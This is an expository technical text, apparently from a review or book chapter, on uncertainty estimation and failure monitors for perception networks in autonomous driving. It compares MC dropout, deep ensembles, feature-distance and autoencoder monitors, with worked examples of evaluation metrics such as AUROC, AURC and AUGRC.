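Thinned-out networks do not always disagree more where data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on artificial curves whose true values they knew everywhere. They took 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a curve and left a gap in the middle. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a network with MC dropout, and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

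All three models fitted the curve better with more points. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave narrow 95% intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout intervals had roughly the same width everywhere. Noisier data widened them, but no more in the gap than outside it. In a second test, on a surface with a hole in the training data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole. Its variance stayed constant, so a monitor using it could not have distinguished those errors from the good predictions around them.

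The variance was similarly flat for each of four random starting points, but the predictions differed between starting points, most of all where data were missing. Combining several dropout networks therefore gave intervals closer to the Bayesian ones, and combining networks without dropout gave intervals that were closer still.

Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. Their networks were tiny and performed regression on artificial data, so a large image classifier may behave differently. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Gal and Ghahramani, who trained much larger networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and extrapolated beyond them. In those networks, dropout uncertainty increased far from the data with ReLU units but stayed bounded with TanH units, whose output levels off for large inputs.

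Some simple arithmetic suggests how both results can be right. Consider only the last layer of a regression network, where the output is a sum of hidden values h_i multiplied by weights w_i. Suppose each unit drops out with probability q, and the software scales up the remaining units to keep the average output unchanged. The variance of the output is then

q / (1 − q) × Σ_i (w_i h_i)².

The variance formula includes the sizes of the weights and hidden values but not the number of nearby training examples. In a gap between two groups of training points, the hidden values may be about as large as on either side, so the variance may not rise. Far outside the training data, ReLU values keep growing and the variance grows with them, while TanH values level off. Dropout in earlier layers complicates the full calculation. Engineers should check on their own network whether the variance rises for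 a known condition, such as rain, that they withheld from training.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave this recipe:

1. Choose the number of networks M, with five as the default.
2. Start each network from different random weights.
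3. Train each one on the full training set, in a different random order.
4. Average the M sets of probabilities, as with dropout runs.

They also suggested adding slightly altered training images, chosen to increase the network's error, but found that this step wasn't always necessary.

Members differ only because of their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so if the training set had ten rainy frames, an average member would train on about six of them.

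Random starting points work because a network's weights can settle on many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that separately trained networks tend to reach different solutions, whereas dropout runs stay close to a single one. Training makes the different solutions give similar answers on a familiar frame, but their answers can differ on a snowy one.

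Larger ensembles perform better, but the gains shrink as networks are added. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Weiss and Tonella tested ensembles of 2 to 50 networks and suggest using about 20, far more than most teams train.

Ensemble members can also make the same mistake. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters, so none of the ten possible answers was correct. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. They had all learned from the same digits that a vertical stroke means 1, and starting from different random weights doesn't remove a pattern that all the data support. Similarly, if every "give way" sign in the training footage stood beside a hedge, five networks could all learn to rely on the hedge, and they would confidently give the same wrong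 answer when a different sign stood beside it.

### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

Repeated dropout runs and ensembles both produce several predictions for one input, so the same formulas can summarise them. The entropy of the averaged probabilities measures total uncertainty. It can be high because the individual predictions are uncertain or because they differ from one another, and a short derivation separates these two causes.

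Write p_mk for the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄_k for the average over M members. The total entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log₂ p̄_k.

Replacing the p̄_k in front of the logarithm with the average it stands for gives

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂ p̄_k.

Since log₂ p̄_k equals log₂ p_mk − log₂(p_mk / p̄_k), the expression splits in two:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂(p_mk / p̄_k).

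The first term, the expected entropy, is the average of the members' entropies. The second is the mutual information between the class and the choice of member. It measures how much the members disagree and is zero only when they all give the same probabilities. Researchers usually take expected entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

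Suppose five members each give a probability for "stop", with the rest going to "give way". In all three cases below the average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit:

| Probabilities of "stop" | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

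In the middle row, each member that gives 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of 0.286 bits, and the undecided member has 1 bit. The expected entropy is therefore (4 × 0.286 + 1) / 5 = 0.43 bits, which leaves 0.57 bits for disagreement.

Gillis and Trappenberg review the criticism that mutual information can understate how much the members differ. In the bottom row, for example, two members favour "stop" and two favour "give way", yet the mutual information is close to zero because none of them is very confident.

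For failure prediction, total entropy is usually the safer choice. If the average probabilities are accurate, in each row the network has an even chance of being wrong, but a monitor using mutual information would rank the top row as perfectly safe. Mutual information is more useful for deciding what to do about a difficult input. High disagreement suggests collecting more training data of that kind, while high expected entropy suggests getting a better image or asking a person.

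Weiss and Tonella also describe a simpler measure of disagreement, the variation ratio, which is the share of members whose top class differs from the ensemble's answer. With five members it can take only a few values, such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4. As a result, many inputs tie and the monitor's threshold can't be set finely.

### What disagreement can miss

An ensemble's mutual information can't exceed log₂ M, where M is the number of members. The average probability p̄_k is at least p_mk / M for any member m, so the ratio p_mk / p̄_k is never more than M. With five members the limit is 2.32 bits for any input. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, derive a related bound and argue that inputs with different degrees of unfamiliarity can get similar scores. The log₂ M limit matters mostly for networks with more classes than members, because mutual information also can't exceed log₂ K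 for K classes.

Their experiment points to a more serious problem. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Many CIFAR-10 photographs also had high total entropy, so a threshold that rejected the house numbers would also have rejected them. Some of these were probably misclassified, though, so rejecting them would have helped with failure prediction.

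Aldomà and colleagues also found that mutual information rose with expected entropy. The formula separates the two quantities exactly, but that doesn't mean each isolates a different cause. The researchers conclude that a system needs a separate estimate of how probable the input itself is. This would help when all the ensemble members are confidently wrong about an input, provided the estimate is low for that input.

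### The regression version

For steering angles, variance takes the place of entropy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give each network two outputs, a predicted angle μ and a variance σ², and train it to minimise

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

where y is the correct angle. Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but the logarithm makes it costly to do so for every frame. The network therefore learns to predict a large variance where its training errors are large.

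The total variance of the ensemble's prediction is

(1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)².

The average of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted angles estimates epistemic uncertainty. At the fork in the road, all five members might predict 0 degrees with a variance of 9. The total uncertainty is then 9, all of it aleatoric. In snow, they might predict −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The angles have a variance of 8, so the total is again 9, but most of it is epistemic. Weiss and Tonella describe a version that averages only the members' variances. It would give the snowy frame a score of 1 because it leaves out the disagreement between the predicted angles.

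The variance formula of Gal and Ghahramani is similar, but its aleatoric part is a constant estimated for the whole dataset, so it can't change how the monitor ranks inputs. If all the dropout runs predict steering between the two roads at the fork, their variance is low and the monitor accepts the frame. Engineers can avoid this by giving the dropout network a variance output as well.

### Distances in hidden features

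A feature distance measures how far an input's hidden values are from those of the training images, without using the network's answer. An input can lie far from every training class and still be well on one side of the boundary between two classes, which gives it high softmax confidence. A feature distance should flag such an input.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score for trained classifiers. It needs no retraining:

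1. Run the training images through the network and record the features f(x) at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the mean features μ_c of each class c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix S, which describes how features vary around their class means and how they vary together.
4. For a new input, compute the distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

d(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The matrix S⁻¹ adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the mean on the first feature scores 25, while one 5 units away on the second scores only 0.25, because differences of that size are common for the second feature.

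All classes share one covariance matrix because most have too few examples to estimate their own reliably, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries to estimate. Sharing especially helps rare classes, although a mean computed from a handful of images is still imprecise.

The Mahalanobis score works best if the features of each class have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this statistically and found that the features were not Gaussian. Their alternative makes no assumption about the distribution. They scale every feature vector to length one, store the vectors of all training images, and score a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest stored vector. They tried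 ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

The choice of k affects how the monitor treats rare inputs. If the training set has ten rainy frames and k is 5, a new rainy frame has enough close neighbours to look familiar. If k is 50, the search must reach beyond the rainy frames, and the new frame looks unusual. A larger k is safer if the network drives badly in rain, but causes false alarms if it drives well. Nearest neighbours also suit the steering network because it has no classes to compute means for.

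How well feature distances detect unfamiliar images can vary greatly with the kind of image. Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on several other image collections. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 98.6% on one set of scene photographs, iSUN, and 69.6% on another, Places365. The nearest-neighbour score varied less, at 95.5% and 89.9%, and which method did better depended on the test set.

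The choice of layer also matters, because early layers respond to details such as colour and texture, while later ones respond to the differences between classes. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often detected unfamiliar images better than the final one. But an unusual texture doesn't always cause an error, as the rulers in the skin photographs showed, so an engineer who chooses the layer by its OOD results may end up with a monitor that detects unusual-looking images rather than likely errors. An ambiguous image may also receive a low distance because it is close to familiar images of two classes, even though the network is likely to get it wrong. Using errors on a validation set to choose the layer and k reduces this mismatch between distance and error, but the score still contains no information about which answer the network gave.

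### What a fair comparison requires

Every method should use the same network design and training data. The simplest arrangement is to train one network with dropout and use it for softmax confidence, MC dropout and the feature distances, then train more copies to complete the ensemble. Weiss and Tonella used the same network for softmax and dropout, so both scores came from the same weights.

The cost of the methods still differs:

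| Method | Training | Work per input | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or entropy | One network | One run | None |
| MC dropout | One network with dropout | T runs | None |
| Deep ensemble | M networks | M runs | M − 1 more networks |
| Mahalanobis distance | One network, then one pass over the training images | One run and a distance to each class | Class means and one matrix |
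| Nearest neighbours | One network, then one pass over the training images | One run and a search | Features of every training image |

For CIFAR-10 with 512 features, the Mahalanobis score requires storing about 270,000 numbers and the nearest-neighbour score about 26 million. Sun and colleagues note that modern software can search even very large collections in milliseconds. An ensemble takes the most compute to train, and Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal compute where possible. One way is to include in the comparison a single larger network that takes as long to train as the whole ensemble.

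**Tuning.** Each method should get a similar number of tuning attempts on the same validation images, none of which appear in the final test. In Lee and colleagues' results, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 89.9% and the basic Mahalanobis score had 93.9%. Adding a small adjustment to each input and combining several layers raised the Mahalanobis score to 99.1%. Both additions have settings to tune, so the gap between the final version and plain softmax partly reflects how much each was tuned.

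Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, found that a network reached its best results on different measures at different points in training. The choice of when to stop can therefore favour one measure over another, so evaluators should fix the stopping rule beforehand. Lafage and colleagues also built a software library that trains and tests ensembles, dropout and several other methods with the same routines, which removes some accidental differences between setups.

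**Random starting points.** Results from a single training run can depend on the random starting point. When Djupskås and colleagues trained their small dropout network from 100 random starting points, its mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. Evaluators should repeat each comparison from several starting points and report the spread. Each repeat for an ensemble means training all its members again, so five repeats with five members each require 25 networks. Reusing members in different combinations requires less training, but the results are no longer independent and the spread will look too small.

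**Accuracy.** Averaging several networks or dropout runs changes the predictions as well as the uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of five networks made fewer errors than one network on ImageNet, and Gal and Ghahramani found that averaging dropout runs improved predictions over an ordinary run. This makes it harder to compare methods by the share of errors a monitor catches. Suppose a single network misreads 100 of 1,000 signs and its monitor catches 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. An ensemble reads 40 of those 60 signs correctly, and its monitor catches the other 20, so 40 errors still get through. The ensemble misreads fewer signs, but the share of errors caught falls from 60% to 33%.

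Evaluators should therefore report each method's accuracy without a monitor. To measure the ensemble's uncertainty score alone, they can keep the single network's answers and use the ensemble only to decide which ones to reject, so that every method is tested on the same errors. They should also test the ensemble with its own answers, because that is the system a car would run.

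## Setting up external monitors that look only at the input

Engineers can build an external monitor without running the network it protects. They need the network's training images and a way to measure how much a new image differs from them. The older approach is to train an autoencoder on those images, and a newer one is to compare images using the features of a large pretrained vision model.

### How an autoencoder monitor works

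An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder compresses an image x into a short code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image x′. Building a monitor from it takes four steps:

1. Collect the monitored network's training images, without their labels.
2. Train the autoencoder to minimise the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference over all n pixel values: e(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)².
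3. Record the errors on ordinary images and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.
4. At run time, reconstruct each new image and reject it if its error is above the threshold.

The code has to be short. If it could hold the whole image, the autoencoder could learn to copy any image, familiar or not. With a short code, the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as grey road below blue sky, so it should reconstruct a snowy road badly.

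SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella built for self-driving cars, applies these steps to frames from the front camera. It sets the threshold by fitting a statistical distribution to the errors from normal driving, and it averages the error over several recent frames so that a single odd frame doesn't stop the car. Stocco and colleagues tried four autoencoders and a recurrent network (LSTM) that predicts each frame from the frames before it. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) describes the best version as a variational autoencoder with only two numbers in each code. This type of autoencoder learns a probability distribution over codes.

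### SelfOracle's original test

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator. They recorded about 125,000 frames of human driving on three tracks and trained three published steering networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, until each could complete several laps without crashing. Each network then drove each track under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was normal, and the other seven added rain, snow, fog, a day–night cycle, or the cycle combined with one kind of weather. The intensity of these added conditions rose and fell every minute.

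To count as a correct prediction, an alarm had to fall in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road, which would leave time to react. These are the results with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate in normal driving:

| Monitor | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
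| Single-layer autoencoder | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| LSTM | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction reports a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results put that rate at 4.6%. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms in normal driving to 0.2%, but it also reduced the share of failures predicted to 56%. The LSTM's poor result comes mostly from its threshold, since its AUROC of 91.5% was close to the variational autoencoder's 92.4%.

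In changed conditions, the variational autoencoder raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones. Its predictions were almost as good six seconds before a failure as just before it, but Stocco and colleagues warn that the gradual build-up of bad weather may be partly responsible. The monitor may have been detecting the weather rather than the approaching failure. The test also suited an input-only monitor, because all three networks drove reliably in normal conditions and the changed conditions caused the failures.

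### Monitors built on pretrained vision models

DeepRoad was the weakest monitor in that test, apart from the two with overly strict thresholds. It was an early version of the newer approach. It extracts features with VGG19, a network pretrained on ImageNet, reduces them to three numbers per image, and measures the distance to the nearest training images. Stocco and colleagues had to write their own implementation, and the method needs so much memory that they could use only 3,000 training images.

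Encoders have improved greatly since then. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) run every training image through a pretrained encoder and fit a density model to the resulting feature vectors. At run time, the monitor encodes each new image and rejects it if its features have low density, meaning that few training images had similar ones. Internal methods based on feature distances work similarly, but they take the features from the monitored network itself.

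They compared encoders from four families. CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions, DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects that match a text description. They combined these with five ways of scoring the features:

- the average similarity to all training images;
- the similarity to the mean training vector;
- a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary between familiar and unusual vectors;
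- a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training vectors as several bell-shaped clusters;
- a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from the feature distribution to a single bell-shaped one, from which it can calculate densities.

Most tests used German street scenes from the Cityscapes collection as the familiar images. The unfamiliar images included real road hazards, artificially inserted objects, artificial fog, rain and lens flare, and street scenes from India. A separate test used real photographs for both sets, with clear weather as familiar and fog, night, rain and snow as unfamiliar.

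Keser and colleagues also ran seven internal methods on a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. That network used ResNet-50, a common design, so the fairest comparison is with external encoders of the same design. These are AUROC values in percent for detecting the unfamiliar images:

| Monitor | Real hazards | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
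| External: Grounding DINO with flow | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| External: CLIP ResNet-50 with mixture | 90 | 89 | 85 | 85 |
| External: ImageNet ResNet-50 with mixture | 76 | 84 | 92 | 94 |
| Internal: GradNorm | 80 | 45 | 98 | 99 |
| Internal: nearest neighbours | 68 | 49 | 57 | 42 |
| Internal: entropy | 60 | 61 | 64 | 70 |

The best external monitor performed best in every condition, but GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, beat both monitors with ResNet-50 encoders in fog and rain. The advantage of external monitoring therefore depends on the encoder as well as the approach. CLIP's broader training helped with new objects, while ImageNet training was enough for weather.

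The density model mattered just as much for some encoders. On inserted objects, Grounding DINO's AUROC was 99% with a flow, 76% with a mixture and 60% with average similarity, while the largest CLIP ResNet scored 93% or 94% with all five density models. An engineer therefore has to choose the encoder and density model together.

Even the best combination missed subtler changes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of the real rain photographs. Artificial raindrops on the lens were easy to detect, but the real photographs mostly showed wet roads instead.

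The results above concern OOD detection, but Keser and colleagues also tested whether the monitor helps to avoid errors. They used it to filter Indian street scenes for three segmentation networks trained on German ones. Keeping only the quarter of images that the monitor scored as most familiar raised the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 43.6% to 49.4% for one network, from 45.9% to 50.5% for another and from 34.2% to 38.4% for the smallest. The score therefore carries some information about errors, but these gains are small for a filter that discards three quarters of the input.

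Some researchers now use vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image, as separate monitors. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) applies one to real driving data to try to detect anomalies in what a scene means as well as how it looks.

### What each kind needs

| | Autoencoder | Pretrained encoder with density model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The network's training images | The same images, plus an encoder already trained on a large collection |
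| Labels | None | None for the training images |
| Examples of failure | None | None, though Keser and colleagues used a few OOD images to set the threshold |
| Access to the network | None | None |
| Memory | The autoencoder | The encoder and the density model |

Either kind can need a lot of memory. Grewal and colleagues measured 27.6 GB for SelfOracle, compared with 1.37 GB for an ensemble of 50 steering networks. The SelfOracle figure seems far too high for the autoencoder alone and probably reflects the implementation. The reconstruction monitor that Ferreira and colleagues tested on traffic signs needed 98.9 MB because it used a separate model for each of 43 classes, while a monitor based on the classifier's output needed 1.5 MB.

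Among the pretrained encoders, the better version of Grounding DINO processed 16 large images per second on a data-centre graphics card, and the fastest CLIP encoders processed about 63. A car could save time by checking only one frame in every two or three. Average similarity is too slow for real-time use because it compares each new image with every training image.

### How external monitors go wrong

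An autoencoder can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders, which keep only the main directions in which the training data vary. Such an autoencoder exactly reconstructs any input made up entirely of those directions, however far the input lies from the training data.

They show that a simple ReLU autoencoder can behave the same way. Suppose all training points lie on a diagonal line between (1, 1) and (10, 10), so one number can encode each point. The autoencoder can extend the line and reconstruct (1000, 1000) with an error of 0. It turns (5, 6) into (5.5, 5.5), for an error of 0.25, so the monitor rates the point near the training data as more unusual than the distant one.

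Pixel values have limits, so no photograph can be that far from the training data. But Bouman and Heskes also found failures on real images, and an autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct inputs that fall between two groups of training data. A shorter code makes the autoencoder less likely to simply copy its input, but it doesn't remove these problems. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing OOD detectors in reinforcement learning, therefore warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

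External monitors also flag harmless changes in appearance. Reconstruction error gives every pixel equal weight, whether it shows a lane marking or a cloud. Suppose a dog fills 1% of a frame and the autoencoder gets each of its pixels wrong by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dog adds 0.0025 to the average squared error. Haze that causes an error of 0.1 at every pixel adds 0.01, four times as much, even if the car can steer through it safely. Monitors that use pretrained features don't average pixel errors, but they can still flag harmless differences. With a threshold that accepted 95% of German scenes, the best monitor from Keser and colleagues rejected essentially every Indian scene, including any that the segmentation networks handled well.

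A monitor's false alarms can outweigh its benefit even on familiar inputs. When Ferreira and colleagues added the reconstruction monitor to their traffic sign classifier, the combined system's score on familiar images fell from 0.96 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Two internal monitors lowered the score to 0.64 and 0.50, so external monitors aren't the only ones with this weakness.

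An external monitor uses only the input, so its response to a given frame is the same however well the network drives. In SelfOracle's test, Chauffeur had 121 failures to predict and DAVE-2 had 196. About 20% of the variational autoencoder's alarms were correct for Chauffeur, compared with 33% for DAVE-2. This difference is what one would expect if weather that Chauffeur could handle triggered many of the alarms. An external monitor can also miss failures because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey, an autoencoder may generalise differently from the network it monitors. It may therefore accept rainy frames that the network can't handle.

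A badly trained network on ordinary inputs is the hardest case for these monitors, because nothing in the image is unusual. Grewal and colleagues ran SelfOracle alongside deliberately damaged steering networks in sunny weather. It did worse than ensembles or dropout, predicting 57% of failures on average, compared with 95% in extreme weather. It probably predicted some of them because a simulated car that steers badly drifts towards the edge of the road, where its camera records views that are rare in the training data. This would also explain why SelfOracle caught 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. A sign classifier doesn't move the camera, so its errors wouldn't produce unusual images for a monitor to detect.

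### When independence is an advantage

Because an external monitor is separate from the network, it cannot detect the network's faults, but those faults also do not affect its score. It can therefore still detect snow that the network maps onto familiar features. An autoencoder is only partly independent of the network because it learns from the same images and inherits their gaps. A pretrained encoder has learned from many other images, but the density model still depends on the network's training set.

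An external monitor also leaves the network unchanged. Grewal and colleagues could use existing DAVE-2 networks with SelfOracle but had to train new ones to test dropout and ensembles. External monitors are therefore attractive for a closed network bought from a supplier. However, Grewal and colleagues note that such monitors are not true black-box methods, because they need the network's training images, which a supplier may also withhold. A buyer could instead train the monitor on images from conditions in which the network has passed its tests, so that it flags images from outside those conditions.

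That arrangement comes close to the case in which Ferreira and colleagues consider input monitoring effective: the operating conditions are clearly defined, and the network is reliably correct within them. Rejecting everything outside those conditions then does little harm, and the monitor misses few errors inside them. A robot in one warehouse with fixed lighting might meet both requirements. A car on public roads probably won't, so it also needs a monitor that responds to the network's own errors.

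Even in the warehouse, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats comparing inputs with the training data as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on sensors, data flow, processing delays and the network's outputs. When the comparison reveals a lasting change, engineers may need to retrain both the network and the monitor and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. If they retrain only the steering network on snow, the old monitor will keep rejecting snowy frames that the network can now handle.

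## Scoring the monitors and setting thresholds

Some metrics measure how well a monitor's scores rank wrong predictions above right ones, regardless of threshold, while others measure the quality of its decisions at one threshold. A comparison needs both kinds, because a monitor that ranks well is still of little use if engineers can't find a good threshold for it.

### AUROC

AUROC compares every wrong prediction with every right one and counts how often the wrong one has the higher uncertainty. A tie counts as half:

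AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of errors × number of correct predictions).

Suppose the sign network reads eight signs and gets three wrong. The errors have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the correct predictions have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The error at 0.9 outranks all five correct predictions, the one at 0.6 outranks four, and the one at 0.3 outranks three. Of the 15 pairs of an error and a correct prediction, 12 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.80.

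AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare a softmax confidence with a reconstruction error even though their units differ. But it requires a single score per input, so it can't directly evaluate two monitors with separate thresholds.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. Suppose the test set had ten copies of each correct prediction. AUROC would still be 0.80, but catching the two highest-scoring errors would now mean rejecting ten correct predictions instead of one. Weiss and Tonella (2021) therefore prefer average precision when errors are rare (*Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*). Precision is the share of rejected predictions that are wrong, and average precision is the mean of the precision values at the points where the monitor catches another error. In the original example, these values are 1/1,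 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. With the extra copies, they are 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, which average 0.43. But because average precision changes with the error rate, its values aren't comparable between test sets with different error rates.

### Risk, coverage and the accuracy of the network

AUROC doesn't measure how many predictions the monitor accepts or how many of those are wrong. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots selective risk against coverage for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The network misclassified about 29% of all test images, but only about 6% of the half with the highest softmax confidence.

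They summarise the curve by the area under it, called AURC. To compute it, accept the predictions one at a time, starting with the least uncertain, and average the selective risks. Here are the eight signs again:

| Predictions accepted | Latest score | Latest prediction | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Right | 0 | 0 |
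| 3 | 0.2 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.4 | Right | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.7 | Right | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The AURC, the average of the selective risks, is 0.181, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that AURC estimates the expected error rate if coverage were chosen at random. Developers would not choose a car's coverage at random, so AURC gives weight to coverages that would never be used.

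Even a perfect monitor has an AURC above zero, because it must eventually accept the errors as coverage approaches 100%. If the three errors came last in the example, the area would be 0.103. The difference between the two areas, 0.077, is the excess AURC. For a large test set and an error rate r, the best possible area is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

A more accurate network gets a better AURC even if its monitor is no better. If a monitor assigns scores at random, the selective risk is about equal to the network's error rate at every coverage, and so is the AURC. A random monitor on a network with a 2% error rate therefore has an AURC of 0.020, slightly better than the 0.021 of a perfect monitor on a network with a 20% error rate.

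Ensembles benefit from this effect because they usually make fewer errors. In Weiss and Tonella's tests on CIFAR-10, an ensemble was 86% accurate before any monitor rejected inputs, compared with 82% for a single network. With random scores, this difference alone would lower the AURC from 0.18 to 0.14.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use excess AURC as their main measure to remove the influence of accuracy, but it removes only part of that influence. With random scores, the excess would still fall from 0.163 for the single network to 0.130 for the ensemble, although both monitors would be equally useless. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes dividing the excess by that of a random monitor, so that for any network a perfect monitor scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The monitor in the eight-sign example scores 0.28 on this scale.

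### AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC for another reason, which rescaling doesn't address. It gives too much weight to a few confident errors. An error accepted in position i out of n adds

(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the area. With 1,000 predictions, an error in first place therefore counts about 11 times as much as one in 500th place.

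Their alternative, AUGRC, replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted, which they call generalized risk. This is the last column of the table. Joining its values with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.117. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC also has an exact relation to accuracy and AUROC:

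AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)².

For the eight signs, this is 0.2 × 0.625 × 0.375 + ½ × 0.375², which is again 0.117. The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds, and the second is the AUGRC that a perfect monitor would have. By this formula, AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed.

A method can have a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and worse ranking. Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10, where MC dropout with entropy had a better AURC than DeepGamblers even though DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking. A few confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images caused the reversal. Differences in AURC may therefore partly reflect chance in how monitors score badly labelled images. In their wider comparison of 13 methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the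 top three on five of six datasets.

AUGRC is a good measure of the network and monitor together, but a better AUGRC doesn't show which of the two improved. AUROC on one fixed set of predictions is the better measure of the uncertainty scores alone.

### Supervised accuracy

A deployed system uses a single threshold, so its monitor must also be evaluated at that threshold. Weiss and Tonella use supervised accuracy, which is the accuracy of the accepted predictions. They report it with the acceptance rate because a monitor could reach 100% supervised accuracy by accepting only one easy input.

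One study tested softmax confidence as a monitor on handwritten digits, with a threshold intended to reject 10% of correct predictions on ordinary images. On corrupted digits, the network's accuracy was 74% without the monitor. The monitor accepted 48% of the corrupted digits, and accuracy on those (the supervised accuracy) was 96%. Out of every 100 corrupted digits, it accepted about 46 correct answers and 2 errors, and rejected 28 correct answers and 24 errors.

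Weiss and Tonella combine the two numbers in an S₁ score, their harmonic mean:

S₁ = 2 × supervised accuracy × acceptance rate / (supervised accuracy + acceptance rate).

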